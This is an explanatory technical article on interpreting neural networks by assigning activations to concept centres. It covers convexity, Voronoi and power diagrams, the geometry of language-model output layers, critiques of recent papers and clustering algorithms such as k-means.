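# Explaining neural networks by assigning their representations to concept centres

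## How a network can be explained by concept centres

A neural network produces an output by passing an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, through a series of layers. Between layers, the input is represented as lists of numbers. Concept-based interpretability research tries to connect these numbers to concepts people already have, such as "beak" or "sunny". In one family of methods, a researcher finds a set of reference points among the lists of numbers, treats each point as the centre of a concept, and explains a new input by the centre or centres nearest to its representation.

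### Activations and distance

An activation, or representation, is the list of numbers that one layer produces for one input. A list of 768 numbers can be treated as a point in a 768-dimensional space, called the layer's activation space. Schwalbe (2022), in *Concept Embedding Analysis*, calls it the latent space. Many image networks produce a separate activation for each patch of the image, and a language model produces one for each token, a word or piece of a word that it processes as a unit.

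Later layers work from what earlier layers pass on, so if two inputs have nearly the same activation, the rest of the network will usually treat them nearly alike. Training rewards the same answer for two different pictures of a heron, which tends to bring their activations together. *Individual differences among deep neural network models* uses this link between distance and processing to compare networks. The researchers trained several copies of two image classifiers on ten categories of small photographs, recorded the activations for 1,000 test pictures, and measured the distance between every pair. The copies of each design differed only in their random starting weights and scored within 1.5 percentage points of each other. Even so, the arrangement of the pictures came to differ between copies in the deeper layers. Whether two pictures have similar activations can therefore depend on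 the trained copy as well as the layer.

What the activations in a region have in common also varies. *From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) builds on earlier findings that language model activations cluster by meaning and leave much of the space empty. One region in Llama-3.1-8B covers several film genres, while another contains little but the token "National" in various contexts. Regions formed around a particular token more often in the smaller model, Gemma-2-2B, and around a theme more often in Llama.

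### A direction or a place

A concept in activation space is commonly pictured as either a direction or a region around a centre. In the first picture, the direction is a vector *w*, and moving along it means more of the concept. The score of an activation *x* is the dot product *w·x* (multiply the matching coordinates and add up the results). Adding *t* copies of *w* to *x* raises the score by *t* times the squared length of *w*, so the score can rise without limit. In the second picture, an activation belongs to the concept if it lies close enough to the centre, or closer to it than to any other concept's centre. Moving the activation towards the centre makes its membership firmer, but continuing along the same line takes it past the centre and eventually into a different concept.

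A direction suits a question like "how much is this face smiling?" and a region suits "which kind of thing is this?"

Concept activation vectors are the standard example of directions learned from labels. A user collects pictures with and without a concept, then trains a linear classifier to separate the network's activations for the two sets at one layer. The classifier's weight vector is the concept activation vector. Been Kim and colleagues introduced the idea in 2018 with TCAV, a method that measures how sensitive the network's output is to a small step along that vector.

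A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns, without labels, to rewrite each activation as a weighted sum of a few vectors from a long learned list. Researchers usually read each vector as a concept direction and its weight as the amount of that concept present. Shafran and colleagues describe SAEs as the predominant method of this kind for language models.

*Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues, 2024) questions two assumptions behind representing concepts as directions: that a straight line runs from less of a concept to more of it, and that one vector is enough to describe that line. In large object detectors, the paper reports, the activations for one concept spread out unevenly, overlap with those for other concepts and sometimes split into separate sub-concepts. A single vector cannot represent these patterns, whether it is used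 as a direction or as a centre. Representing concepts as regions therefore has an advantage only when a concept has a boundary, a spread or several centres. Shafran and colleagues make a related criticism about language models, where a concept with several dimensions is scattered over many directions that the method does not connect.

Concept centres work less well for concepts that vary by degree. Lee and colleagues suggest that rotating an object might move its activation along a straight line, which a set of centres would divide into arbitrary segments. Some methods therefore assign each activation both a region and a position within it.

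### Conceptual spaces

The idea that concepts are regions of a space is older than the networks to which researchers now apply it. It comes from the theory of conceptual spaces, which the cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors developed as an account of human concepts. In *Conceptual spaces as a framework for knowledge representation*, he offered the theory as the higher-level account of representation that neural networks lacked.

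A conceptual space has quality dimensions, such as pitch, temperature and hue, along which people judge things to be alike or different. *Reasoning about Categories in Conceptual Spaces* (Gärdenfors and Williams, 2001) sets out the basic scheme, in which an object is a point, a concept is a region, and objects that are closer together are more similar. Psychologists can build such a space from people's similarity ratings by multidimensional scaling, which positions items so that their distances match the ratings. Richer concepts combine regions from several groups of dimensions. In an example from *Grounding Psychological Shape Space in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021), the concept of an apple combines the regions for red in colour space, round in shape space and sweet in taste space, with weights for how much each matters.

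Gärdenfors adds the condition that natural categories correspond to convex regions, which *Conceptual Spaces for Cognitive Architectures* (Lieto, Chella and Frixione, 2017) gives as his Criterion P. A region is convex if it contains every point on the straight line between any two of its points. A learner who knows that two shades are red can then conclude that the shades between them are red too, which would help explain how people learn concepts from few examples.

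The theory also covers typicality. In the 1970s, experiments by the psychologist Eleanor Rosch showed that people regard some members of a category as better examples than others. For instance, they recognise a robin as a bird faster than they recognise a penguin as one. The most representative member of a category is its prototype. In the version Lieto and colleagues give, the prototype is the central point of the category's region, and objects closer to that point are more typical. Gärdenfors and Williams instead start with a set of prototypes and assign every other point to the nearest one. With straight-line distance, this divides the space into convex regions called Voronoi cells. Concept-centre methods apply the same rule to activations. In machine learning, however, "prototype" usually means, more narrowly, a centre that is part of the network making the prediction.

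Researchers dispute this account even for people. Lieto and colleagues review evidence that some people categorise a new object by comparing it with examples they remember, a few rely on prototypes, and others do both. In *A case against convexity in conceptual spaces*, Hernández-Conde argues that every argument for convex regions rests on controversial assumptions. Researchers also disagree about prototypes. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025), a study of the vision model DINO, describes Gärdenfors's prototypes as focal points that are often extreme. If the reddest red lies at the edge of the red region, distance from the middle of the region does not measure typicality.

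### From human concepts to networks

Even if the theory is right about people, it doesn't follow that networks work this way. A conceptual space has a handful of dimensions, which the theorist picks because they match human perception, and its distances come from human judgements. An activation space has hundreds or thousands of dimensions produced by training, and the researcher picks the formula for distance. *Grounding Psychological Shape Space in Convolutional Neural Networks* warns that such internal representations are hard to interpret and "not necessarily psychologically grounded". Researchers therefore need to measure whether activations form the kind of regions Gärdenfors describes.

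Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues (2023) measured convexity in *On convex decision regions in deep network representations*. They took pairs of activations that a network assigns to the same class, placed ten evenly spaced points on the line between them, fed each point through the remaining layers, and counted how many the network still assigned to that class. A second version of the test followed chains of neighbouring data points instead of straight lines. Networks for images, audio, text, body movement and medical images all scored well above the level expected from random labels, and further training on the class labels generally raised the scores.

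Part of this result follows from the design of a standard classifier, which ends by comparing one linear score per class. Tětková and colleagues prove that this makes the class regions in the last layer convex, whatever the network has learned. The convexity scores from earlier layers are more informative, but they are not evidence for regions over directions, because a direction with a threshold divides the space into two halves that are both convex and have no centre.

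The network also tended to recognise a class better after the final training if the class's region was more convex beforehand. *Peeking inside AI brains* (Jensen, 2025), a news item from the researchers' university on the later journal version, reports that the more convex the regions are, the better the model learns. The 2023 preprint gives a correlation of 0.24 for straight-line convexity, which accounts for roughly 6% of the variation between classes. *Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep Neural Networks* (Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues, 2025) found that convexity in vision models also correlates with their agreement with human behaviour.

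Language models' representations have matched human categories better than human typicality ratings. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) used 1,049 items in 34 categories from classic psychology experiments, including Rosch's, and clustered the activations of more than 40 language models into as many groups as people use. On a scale where chance gives 0 and perfect agreement gives 1, the match between the clusters and the human categories averaged about 0.45 for the models' input layer and about 0.55 for each model's best layer. Typicality scores computed from the input layer, however, had rank correlations below 0.2 with human ratings for most models. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) reports a more favourable result for category membership, with a prototype-based procedure that put items in the right category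 90.64% of the time, compared with 77.86% with older word vectors.

These findings are compatible, because an item can be categorised correctly as long as it is closer to its own centre than to any other. Matching human typicality judgements is much harder, since the distances must rank the items within a category as people would. The evidence therefore better supports using the nearest centre to assign an input to a category than using its distance from that centre to measure how typical it is.

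### The four steps

A single image patch can illustrate the procedure that most concept-centre methods follow. Suppose a network classifies photographs of birds. One of its middle layers divides each photograph into a 14 by 14 grid of patches and produces an activation of 512 numbers for each patch.

1. **Choose the activations.** The researcher settles on this layer and runs 5,000 photographs through the network, which yields 980,000 patch activations.
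2. **Learn the centres.** A clustering algorithm sorts them into 300 groups and returns the average of each group, its centroid.
3. **Assign a new activation.** A photograph of a puffin arrives. The activation for the patch over its bill lies at distance 6.2 from centre 41, at 7.9 from centre 112, and further from all the rest. A hard assignment links the patch to centre 41 alone, while a soft one would give centre 112 a smaller share.
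4. **Name the centre.** The researcher looks at the 25 patches closest to centre 41. If 21 of them show beaks, "beak" is the obvious name, and the explanation reads: this patch belongs with the beaks.

The network supplies only the activations. The researcher chooses the layer, the number of centres, the measure of distance and the name of each centre. If the other four patches show claws and thorns, "pointed thing against a plain background" would fit all 25, and the clustering gives no basis for choosing between the two names.

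The steps are the same for a language model, with tokens in place of patches. Shafran and colleagues used 100 million activations to fit each set of regions, and the sets had about 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions. The larger sets had a greater share of narrow regions, so the number of centres partly determines what kind of concepts the method finds. To describe a region, an automated pipeline based on the language model GPT-5-mini read 25 text passages that fitted it well. The team checked its answers against those of graduate students. The pipeline and the students could both answer that there was no pattern, but they rarely did. Nearly every region may have been coherent, or a reader asked to find a theme in 25 passages may nearly always find one.

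### Where the centres come from

The bird example uses a post hoc method. It finds the centres after the network has been trained, so deleting all 300 would not change the network's predictions. Other methods build the centres into the network. ProtoPNet, an image classifier, has a layer of prototypes, compares an image's activations with them, and bases its prediction on the similarity scores, so the centres help produce the prediction. This requires training a new network, and the prototypes explain that network rather than the one already in use.

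Concept centres can be found with or without labelled examples. The bird example used no concept labels, and neither does ACE, a 2019 method that groups image segments by their activations and, in Schwalbe's description, takes the centre of each cluster as the concept. Methods without labels can find concepts that nobody thought to look for, but Lee and colleagues note that some of the groups may mean nothing to a person and that someone must still name the others. Labelled examples provide the names from the start, but they take time and money to produce, and the researcher finds only the concepts that were labelled.

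*The Conceptual VAE* (Shaikh, Zemljič and colleagues, 2022) combines labels with a built-in design modelled on Gärdenfors's scheme. The network learns from computer-generated pictures of coloured shapes, each with four labels, such as blue, small, circle and top. Colour, size, shape and position each get a dimension, and each label gets a bell-shaped region on its dimension, with a centre and a width that training adjusts. To classify a new picture, the network predicts a small region for it and selects the label whose region matches best. The colours settle into an orderly sequence along their dimension. But the designers had set aside a dimension for colour and labelled the blue pictures, so the result shows that a network can learn to fit Gärdenfors's scheme when it gets that help. An ordinary network, trained only to name birds or predict the next word, doesn't get that help.

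## The assignment rule and the regions it creates

The puffin patch went to centre 41 because no other centre was closer. In symbols, hard assignment gives an activation *x* to whichever centre *cⱼ* makes this quantity smallest:

‖*x* − *cⱼ*‖²

The double bars mean the length of a vector, so this is the squared Euclidean (straight-line) distance from *x* to the centre. Squaring avoids a square root and does not change the order of the centres by distance.

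### From distances to scores

Multiplying out the square gives

‖*x* − *cⱼ*‖² = ‖*x*‖² − 2*cⱼ·x* + ‖*cⱼ*‖²

The first term on the right is the same for every centre, so it has no effect on which one wins. Dropping it and dividing the rest by −2 turns the search for the smallest distance into a search for the largest score:

*cⱼ·x* − ‖*cⱼ*‖²/2

This is a dot product plus a constant, the kind of score that a linear classifier computes.

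In a plane with two centres, A = (1, 0) and B = (3, 3), the activation *x* = (2, 0.9) has squared distances of 1.81 to A and 5.41 to B, so it belongs to A. Its scores, 1.5 for A and −0.3 for B, give the same assignment. The scores are equal along the line 2*x*₁ + 3*x*₂ = 8.5, which crosses the segment from A to B at its midpoint, at a right angle. In a space with more dimensions, this boundary is a flat surface called a hyperplane.

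With many centres, each pair has a boundary of this kind. A centre's Voronoi cell contains the points at least as close to it as to any other centre, so the cell is the intersection of the half-spaces on its side of each boundary. Half-spaces are convex, and so is any intersection of convex sets, so every cell is convex. This holds even for centres placed at random, so convexity is not evidence of learned concepts, either here or in the last layer of a classifier.

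The scores also show that regions are more like directions than the two pictures suggest. To decide between A and B, we only need to know how far *x* lies along the direction B − A. But assignment depends on the whole list of centres. If we add a third centre at (2, 1), *x* is assigned to it instead of A, although neither *x* nor A has moved. The rule also assigns every activation to a concept, however remote. The point (−50, −50) is more than 70 units from both A and B, and the rule still assigns it to A. A researcher can set a maximum distance beyond which an activation gets no concept, but this gives each cell a curved outer wall.

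### Giving some centres more room

A power diagram, or Laguerre-Voronoi diagram, gives each centre a weight *νⱼ* and subtracts it from the squared distance. An activation goes to the centre with the smallest value of

‖*x* − *cⱼ*‖² − *νⱼ*

This quantity is the Laguerre distance. Suppose A has weight 0 and B has weight 4. B's distance to *x* drops from 5.41 to 1.41, below A's 1.81, so *x* now belongs to B. Any weight for B above 3.6 would have the same effect. The boundary is still flat and at right angles to the line from A to B, but it has moved towards A. Adding the same number to every weight doesn't change the regions, and equal weights produce the plain Voronoi diagram.

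A power diagram is also a flat slice through an ordinary Voronoi diagram that has one more dimension. Lifting A two units above the plane has the same effect as giving B a weight of 4. A's squared distance from *x* becomes 1.81 + 4 = 5.81, so B is the nearest centre without any weights.

The squared distance between the two centres is 13. If B's weight rises above that, the boundary moves past A, so A lies in B's cell and A's own cell is the part of the plane on the far side of the boundary. With three or more centres, a centre can have no cell if the others' weights are large enough compared with its own. Concepts are usually named by looking at the activations closest to their centres, but this is unreliable here because those activations may belong to another concept.

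Balestriero, Cosentino and colleagues (2019) proved in *The Geometry of Deep Networks* that a layer built from common piecewise-linear units divides its input space into the cells of a power diagram. A ReLU unit, for example, outputs its weighted sum when the sum is positive and zero otherwise. All inputs that switch on the same units form one cell, and the cell's centre is the sum of those units' weight vectors. Ten units can produce up to 1,024 cells, and each further layer subdivides them.

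These centres are by-products of the weights, and the theorem doesn't tie any cell to a concept. Balestriero and colleagues also show that changing a single unit moves many centres at once. According to *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026), such a centre is likely to lie outside its own cell. *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026) attributes this to the weights, as in the example with A and B.

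### Angles and spreads

Many researchers compare activations by angle instead of distance. Cosine assignment gives *x* to the centre with the largest value of

*cⱼ·x* / (‖*cⱼ*‖ ‖*x*‖)

which is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For A the cosine is 0.912 and for B it is 0.935, so *x* now belongs to B. A points along the horizontal axis, B points 45 degrees above it, and *x* sits at about 24 degrees, just past the halfway line.

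Dividing by ‖*x*‖ scales every centre's score equally, so cosine assignment is the same as nearest-centre assignment after rescaling every centre to length 1. The cells are still convex with flat boundaries, but every boundary passes through the origin, so the cells fan out from it like slices of a pie. Doubling the length of an activation never changes the concept it is assigned to. This is useful if length reflects something irrelevant, such as the contrast of a photograph, but harmful if it reflects how strongly the concept is present.

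Cosine assignment also depends on where the origin is, but Euclidean assignment does not. Moving the origin to (2, 1.5), halfway between the two centres, changes the cosines to 0.83 for A and −0.83 for B, which reverses the assignment. Subtracting the average activation before comparing angles, a common step in data preparation, is the same kind of shift.

Gaussian assignment lets concepts have different spreads. It treats each concept as a bell-shaped cloud around its centre and gives *x* to the cloud more likely to have produced it. Suppose that the clouds are equally common, that cloud *j* has the same variance *σⱼ²* in every direction, and that the space has *D* dimensions. The winner is then the concept with the smallest value of

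‖*x* − *cⱼ*‖²/*σⱼ²* + *D* ln *σⱼ²*

The first term measures distance in units of the cloud's spread, and the second penalises wide clouds because they spread their probability thinly. Let A be a tight cloud with variance 0.25 and B a loose one with variance 4. The distance terms are 7.24 for A and 1.35 for B, the penalties are −2.77 and 2.77, and the totals are 4.47 and 4.13. B's total is slightly lower, so the rule assigns *x* to B. A soft assignment links *x* to both concepts, about 54% to B and 46% to A.

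When the clouds have different variances, the boundary between them is curved. Under the Euclidean rule, ‖*x*‖² cancelled because it appeared equally in every distance. Here it is divided by a different variance for each cloud, so it doesn't cancel, and the boundary is a circle of radius 1.55 around (0.87, −0.20). A's region is the disc inside, and B's region is everything outside, including the far side of A, so B's region is not convex. The point (−3, 0) is 4 units from A and 6.7 from B, but it belongs to B because A's tight cloud almost never produces a point that far out. If the variances are equal, the boundary is flat again, and a difference in how common the concepts are shifts it, as the weights do in a power diagram.

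### The output layer of a language model

A language model ends with a layer that holds one vector *Wⱼ* for every token in its vocabulary, and sometimes a constant *bⱼ*, called a bias. From the final activation *z* it computes a score *Wⱼ·z* + *bⱼ* for each token, known as the token's logit. The token with the highest logit is the model's top prediction. Ma and Wolfinger (2026), in *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models*, apply the earlier result on power diagrams to this layer. Their theorem, published in July 2026, gives the centres as *Wⱼ*/2 and the weights as *bⱼ* + ‖*Wⱼ*‖²/4. Expanding the Laguerre distance proves it:

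‖*z* − *Wⱼ*/2‖² − (*bⱼ* + ‖*Wⱼ*‖²/4)

= ‖*z*‖² − (*Wⱼ·z* + *bⱼ*)

Since ‖*z*‖² is the same for every token, the smallest Laguerre distance belongs to the token with the largest logit.

The theorem holds for any layer that picks the largest of several linear scores, even one with random weights, so experiments are needed to determine whether the cells correspond to concepts.

A few months earlier, Mabrok (2026) had described the same layer in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* as a plain Voronoi diagram whose centres are the token vectors. His derivation assumes that the model uses the same vectors for reading and predicting tokens (tied weights), that the biases are zero, and that all the vectors have equal length. His formal definition of a token's region omits the equal-length assumption.

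His argument depends on that condition. For example, let A and B be the token vectors of a two-word vocabulary without biases. The logits for *x* are 2 and 8.7, so the model predicts B, even though A is the nearer token vector. Tying the weights does not fix this, since it only determines which vectors the output layer uses. The equal-length condition can be relaxed slightly. If all the vectors lie on a sphere around some point *q*, the diagram is a plain Voronoi diagram with centres *Wⱼ* − *q*. There is no reason to expect a real vocabulary to satisfy this exactly, and Ma and Wolfinger point out that token vectors vary in length.

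In some models the vector lengths vary little. Brett (2026), in *Geometric Properties of the Voronoi Tessellation in Latent Semantic Manifolds*, reports that in Qwen3.5-4B-Base, which has tied weights and 248,320 tokens, the standard deviation of the lengths is under 5% of their mean. Mabrok's description may be a reasonable approximation there, but it can still fail when two logits are close. If two vectors have lengths near *r* that differ by 5%, the nearest vector and the highest logit can disagree whenever the two logits are within about 0.05*r*² of each other.

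Mabrok's measurements avoid the problem because they use logits throughout. He defines the margin of an activation as its highest logit minus its second highest, which is zero on a cell boundary. Dividing the margin by the length of the difference between the vectors of the two highest-scoring tokens gives the distance from the boundary between them. In six models with between 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters, 40% to 51% of positions in Wikipedia text had margins below 0.5. The median margin was 0.49 to 0.54 in the three smaller models and 0.56 to 0.64 in the three larger ones. Brett found a median of 1.03 in Qwen3.5-4B-Base.

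Mabrok also derived and confirmed a law that the share of activations with a margin below a small threshold grows in proportion to that threshold. On logarithmic axes, where exact proportion gives a slope of 1, the six slopes fell between 0.87 and 1.12. This is weak evidence for his larger claim that activations lie on a smooth curved surface divided into concept regions, because almost any smooth distribution of margins would give the same law, as long as it does not thin out or pile up at zero.

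Margins can also change without much effect on what a model can do. Brett trained Qwen for 200 more steps, which raised its median margin on the training text by 28%, but its average scores on six separate benchmarks stayed flat. Tokens that occurred at least 100 times accounted for 84% of the net corrections to the model's top predictions. A wider margin can therefore reflect better prediction of common tokens more than better understanding of concepts.

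### A concept as a cell

Ma and Wolfinger go beyond the theorem and define a concept as one cell of the output layer's diagram. A category is then a union of cells, so "pet" combines the cells for "dog", "cat", "bird" and so on. The definition is precise and needs no labelled examples, but it equates concepts with tokens. "Paris" with a space before it and "Paris" without one are therefore different concepts. A token with two meanings also counts as a single concept, and Ma and Wolfinger acknowledge that "dog" can stand for the animal or for the start of "dogma". A category need not be convex, because a union of convex cells can have gaps or indentations.

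To test the definition, they took words for animals, plants, events and mental processes from WordNet, a database that sorts words by the kind of thing they name. They trained linear classifiers to separate one category from another, using their own representation of each token and two earlier representations. For events against mental processes, their representation had the lowest error in all four models. In Microsoft's Phi-2, for example, its error was 0.180, against 0.192 and 0.213 for the other two. For animals against plants, it was best only in Phi-2, with an error of 0.111 against 0.121, and that difference is much smaller than the standard deviation of about 0.05 between runs.

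They credit the improvement to the weights, but their formulas make that doubtful. The weights enter the test through an extra coordinate, ‖*cⱼ*‖² − *νⱼ*, which reduces to −*bⱼ* with the theorem's centres and weights. In a model without biases, which Ma and Wolfinger describe as the usual kind today, this coordinate is zero for every token, so it cannot help to separate anything. Any advantage in such a model must come from something else, such as how the rival methods transform the token vectors.

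The weights have a larger part in Ma and Wolfinger's account of hierarchy. Their domination score measures how far concept *j* includes concept *k*:

*νⱼ* − *νₖ* − ‖*cⱼ* − *cₖ*‖²

They argue that if the score is positive, the cell of *k* lies inside the cell of *j*, as "dog" lies inside "animal". But the cells of a partition do not overlap, so one can contain another only if the inner cell is empty. Their proof shows only that one point, the centre of *k*, has a smaller Laguerre distance to *j* than to *k*. The same happened when B's weight exceeded 13: A lay on B's side of the boundary but still had its own cell.

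The score could still be a useful signal of hierarchy. For "Dogs" in Phi-2, it retrieved "Pets", "mammalian" and "Animals" as broader concepts, which could not be distinguished from narrower ones by distance alone. The narrower ones included "puppy", but also "furry" and "barking", which are associated with dogs but are not kinds of dog. When the biases are zero, the score is half of *Wⱼ·Wₖ* − ‖*Wₖ*‖², which can be positive only if *j* has the longer vector. A concept can then count as broader only if its vector is longer, whatever the reason for that length.

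In the larger test, Ma and Wolfinger compared a category word's score for each member of its category with its average score for random tokens. Accuracy ranged from 45% to 98% across 16 combinations of model and category. All four results for Gemma-3-270M were above 95%, but the results for mental processes in Pythia-70M and animals in Gemma-2-2B fell below the random baseline. The rival method did little better than chance throughout, but they had to rebuild it without its original list of attributes, which was not public. The test also measures relatedness more than hierarchy, because a word merely associated with "animal" could also score above the random tokens.

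### One partition, many sets of centres

Different centres can produce the same partition. On a line, centres at 0 and 4 put the boundary at 2, and so do centres at 1 and 3. Both pairs assign every point identically, but they make different points typical. The perfect example of the left-hand concept is the point 0 with the first pair and the point 1 with the second.

Plain Voronoi diagrams with many cells in two or more dimensions usually allow only one set of centres. Power diagrams always allow infinitely many, because changing the weights can make up for moving the centres. For a unit that takes the largest of several linear scores, Balestriero and colleagues use the centres *Wⱼ* and the weights 2*bⱼ* + ‖*Wⱼ*‖², while Ma and Wolfinger use the centres *Wⱼ*/2. Both choices give the same cells. In general, multiplying every *Wⱼ* by the same positive number *s* and adding the same vector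 *t* leaves the cells unchanged if the weights are 2*s·bⱼ* + ‖*sWⱼ* + *t*‖².

In the two-word vocabulary, the model predicts B for *x*. If the centres are A and B, *x* is closer to A, with a squared distance of 1.81 against 5.41 for B. If the centres are A/2 and B/2, *x* is closer to B/2, with a squared distance of 0.61 against 3.06 for A/2. Both pairs describe the same model with the same cells, so whether the explanation "*x* lies closest to the centre of A" is true depends on which pair is used.

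The same freedom undermines the domination score. With the centres A/2 and B/2, the score for B over A is 1, so B counts as the broader concept. Shifting both centres by (−3, −3) and adjusting the weights to keep the boundary in place makes the score for A over B 7.5 and the score for B over A negative. This reverses the hierarchy, even though every activation is still assigned to the same concept. Ma and Wolfinger's choice of centres is natural, but the partition does not require it, and a hierarchy based on the score depends partly on that choice.

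The ambiguity arises when someone infers centres from a network's decision regions, but not when a researcher computes them as averages of activations, because the data then determine the centres.

### Cells in the hidden layers

The output layer's cells apply to the activations that enter that layer. Brett tried them on earlier layers of the 32-layer Qwen model and found that in layers 4 to 20 the margins were near zero and unrelated to the quality of the model's final prediction. In layers 24 to 28, positions where the model went on to predict the correct token often still looked ambiguous. The cells reflected prediction quality only in the last two layers.

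Ma and Wolfinger's alternative, the Geometric Lens, runs a hidden activation through the remaining layers before reading it. Those layers normally mix in information from other tokens through attention, but the lens makes the token attend only to itself. It then labels the activation with the token whose cell it reaches. A region in a hidden layer is the set of activations that end with the same label. Such a region may consist of many flat-sided pieces and need not be convex. It has no centre, so the lens uses regions but does not explain anything by closeness to a centre. The flat sides are an approximation in most current models, because these models use smooth units instead of ReLUs.

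Ma and Wolfinger compared the Geometric Lens with the logit lens, which applies the output layer directly to a hidden activation, and Patchscopes, which inserts the activation into a different prompt and reads the model's continuation. For the prompt "The capital of France is", only the Geometric Lens showed that, around layers 20 to 25, Phi-2 favoured "Paris" without a leading space before settling on the grammatical version with one.

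A harder test used prompts with a distraction. In one, Marseille and Lyon have swapped names in a fictional world, and the model must complete a sentence about the city where the Louvre is located. The correct answer is still Paris, but the models named one of the distracting cities more than 90% of the time. Ma and Wolfinger wrote 100 facts each for Paris, London and Berlin with the help of GPT-5.5 and read the answer from layer 20 instead of the last layer. The Geometric Lens had the highest accuracy, or tied for it, in all 12 combinations of four models and three cities. For the Berlin prompts in Phi-2 it reached 49%, compared with 13% for Patchscopes and zero for the logit lens. Its accuracy ranged from 6% for London in Gemma-2-9B to 61% for London in Gemma-2-2B.

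In the experiment, a network that stops attending to the prompt at layer 20 recovers the right city more often than the full network does. Ma and Wolfinger conclude that the lens reveals the model's true internal reasoning, which is a stronger claim than the experiment supports. The activation may already encode "Paris", or the distracting names may mislead the full network through attention in the later layers, which the lens switches off. Changing the activation and observing the full model's answer would help to distinguish these explanations, but they leave such interventions to future work.

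### The choice of distance

Even with fixed centres, the assignment depends on the units of each coordinate. With new centres A = (0, 0) and B = (3, 1), the activation *x* = (1, 1) has squared distances of 2 to A and 4 to B, so it is assigned to A. Halving the first coordinate of every point moves B to (1.5, 1) and *x* to (0.5, 1). The squared distances become 1.25 and 1, so *x* is now assigned to B.

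A network can compensate for this change by doubling the next layer's weights on the first coordinate. That layer then computes the same sums as before, so the network gives the same output for every input. The nearest-centre rule can therefore assign the same input to different concepts in two networks that behave identically. A linear score does not change, because its weight on the first coordinate doubles when the coordinate is halved, which leaves their product the same.

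The argument applies exactly to the units inside an ordinary ReLU layer, but less well to the main stream of activations in a language model. Most current designs divide each activation vector by its overall size before the next block uses it. Stretching one coordinate changes that size by a different amount for each input, so no fixed change of weights can compensate. The whole space can still be rotated, but rotation doesn't change Euclidean distances.

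Researchers can remove the dependence on units by dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation over a large set of activations. Halving a coordinate then doesn't change the distances. But this scaling makes a coordinate that hardly varies, and that the network hardly uses, count as much as any other. The distances also depend on which activations were used to compute the standard deviations. The choice of scaling matters most when several centres are almost equally far away, which is common in hundreds of dimensions.

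Mabrok proposes measuring distance by its effect on the output, since two activations can be close in Euclidean terms and lead to very different predictions. His measure uses Fisher information, a statistical quantity, so the length of a small step depends on how much it changes the probabilities of the next token. In the two-word vocabulary with token vectors (1, 0) and (3, 3), a step along their difference, (2, 3), changes the probabilities. A step along (3, −2) changes both logits equally, which leaves the probabilities unchanged, so its length is zero. Rescaling the coordinates makes no difference, because the measure depends only on the predictions. Mabrok acknowledges that when the model is almost certain of the next token, small steps in any direction barely change the probabilities, so activations with different meanings can count as practically the same point. He suggests adding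 a little Euclidean distance, but this makes the measure depend partly on how the coordinates are scaled.

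## Learning centres by clustering activations

An assignment rule requires a set of centres. If nobody has labelled the activations, a researcher can find these centres by clustering, as in the bird example. The two standard algorithms are k-means and agglomerative clustering. A newer approach, vector quantisation, trains a small neural network along with the centres.

### Assigning and averaging

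To run k-means, the researcher first chooses the number of centres, *K*. The algorithm places *K* starting centres, often on activations picked at random, and then repeats two steps. In the assignment step, it assigns each activation to its nearest centre. In the averaging step, it moves each centre to the mean of the activations assigned to it. The algorithm stops when the assignments no longer change.

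For example, five activations might lie on a line at 1, 2, 6, 7 and 9, with two centres starting at 1 and 2. In the first round, only the activation at 1 joins the first centre. The other four join the second centre, which moves to their mean, 6. The activation at 2 is now closer to the first centre, so it changes group, and the centres move to 1.5 and 7.33. No activation changes group after that.

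With every step, k-means lowers the total squared distance from the activations to their centres, or leaves it as it was:

Σᵢ ‖*xᵢ* − *c*₍ᵢ₎‖²

Here *c*₍ᵢ₎ is the centre that activation *xᵢ* has joined. In the example the total is 26 after the first round and 5.17 after the second. The assignment step cannot raise it, because each activation takes the centre with the smallest distance. The averaging step cannot raise it either. For a group of *n* activations with mean *m*, and any other point *c*,

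Σᵢ ‖*xᵢ* − *c*‖² = Σᵢ ‖*xᵢ* − *m*‖² + *n*‖*m* − *c*‖²

so the mean is the best place for the centre. There are only finitely many ways to divide the activations into groups, so the algorithm must eventually stop.

K-means can stop at a bad answer, though. Suppose four activations sit at the corners of a wide rectangle: (0, 0), (0, 2), (6, 0) and (6, 2). If the centres start at (3, 0) and (3, 2), each is assigned the two activations on one long side. Each centre is already at the mean of its group, so k-means stops with a total squared distance of 36. Grouping the activations by short side instead gives a total of 4. Researchers usually run the algorithm from several starting points and keep the result with the lowest total. A popular variant, k-means++, spreads out the starting centres.

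The centres with the lowest total squared distance may not represent the most sensible concepts, because every activation counts equally towards the total. A concept with only 50 activations adds little to it, so k-means may merge that concept with a neighbour and use the spare centre to split a group of 50,000.

### Merging the closest groups

Agglomerative clustering starts with every activation in a group of its own and merges the two closest groups, over and over, until the desired number remains. There are several ways to define "closest". Ward's rule picks the merge that adds least to the k-means total. For groups with *n₁* and *n₂* members and means *m₁* and *m₂*, the added amount is

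*n₁n₂*/(*n₁* + *n₂*) · ‖*m₁* − *m₂*‖²

On the five activations above, Ward's rule merges 1 with 2 and 6 with 7, and each merge adds 0.5 to the sum of squared distances to the centroids. It then adds 9 to the second pair, which raises the sum by 4.17. The groups and the total of 5.17 are the same as before. On larger data the two algorithms usually disagree, because agglomerative clustering never undoes a merge. One of its groups can contain an activation that is closer to another group's centroid, which cannot happen once k-means has stopped.

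Agglomerative clustering has no random start, so it gives the same clusters every time. It also produces a tree of merges, which a researcher can cut at any level to get more or fewer groups. However, the standard version needs the distance between every pair of activations. For 200,000 activations, that is about 20 billion distances, which take 160 GB of memory at eight bytes each. K-means with 400 centres computes 80 million distances per round for the same data and doesn't have to store them.

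### Clustering pieces of images

*Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) introduced ACE, a method that later work on clustering images followed. ACE explains one class at a time. To explain how a classifier recognises police vans, for example, it cuts 50 photographs of them into segments of neighbouring, similar pixels. It divides each photograph at three scales, into 15, 50 and 80 segments, to capture whole objects, parts of objects, and textures. This yields 7,250 segments in total.

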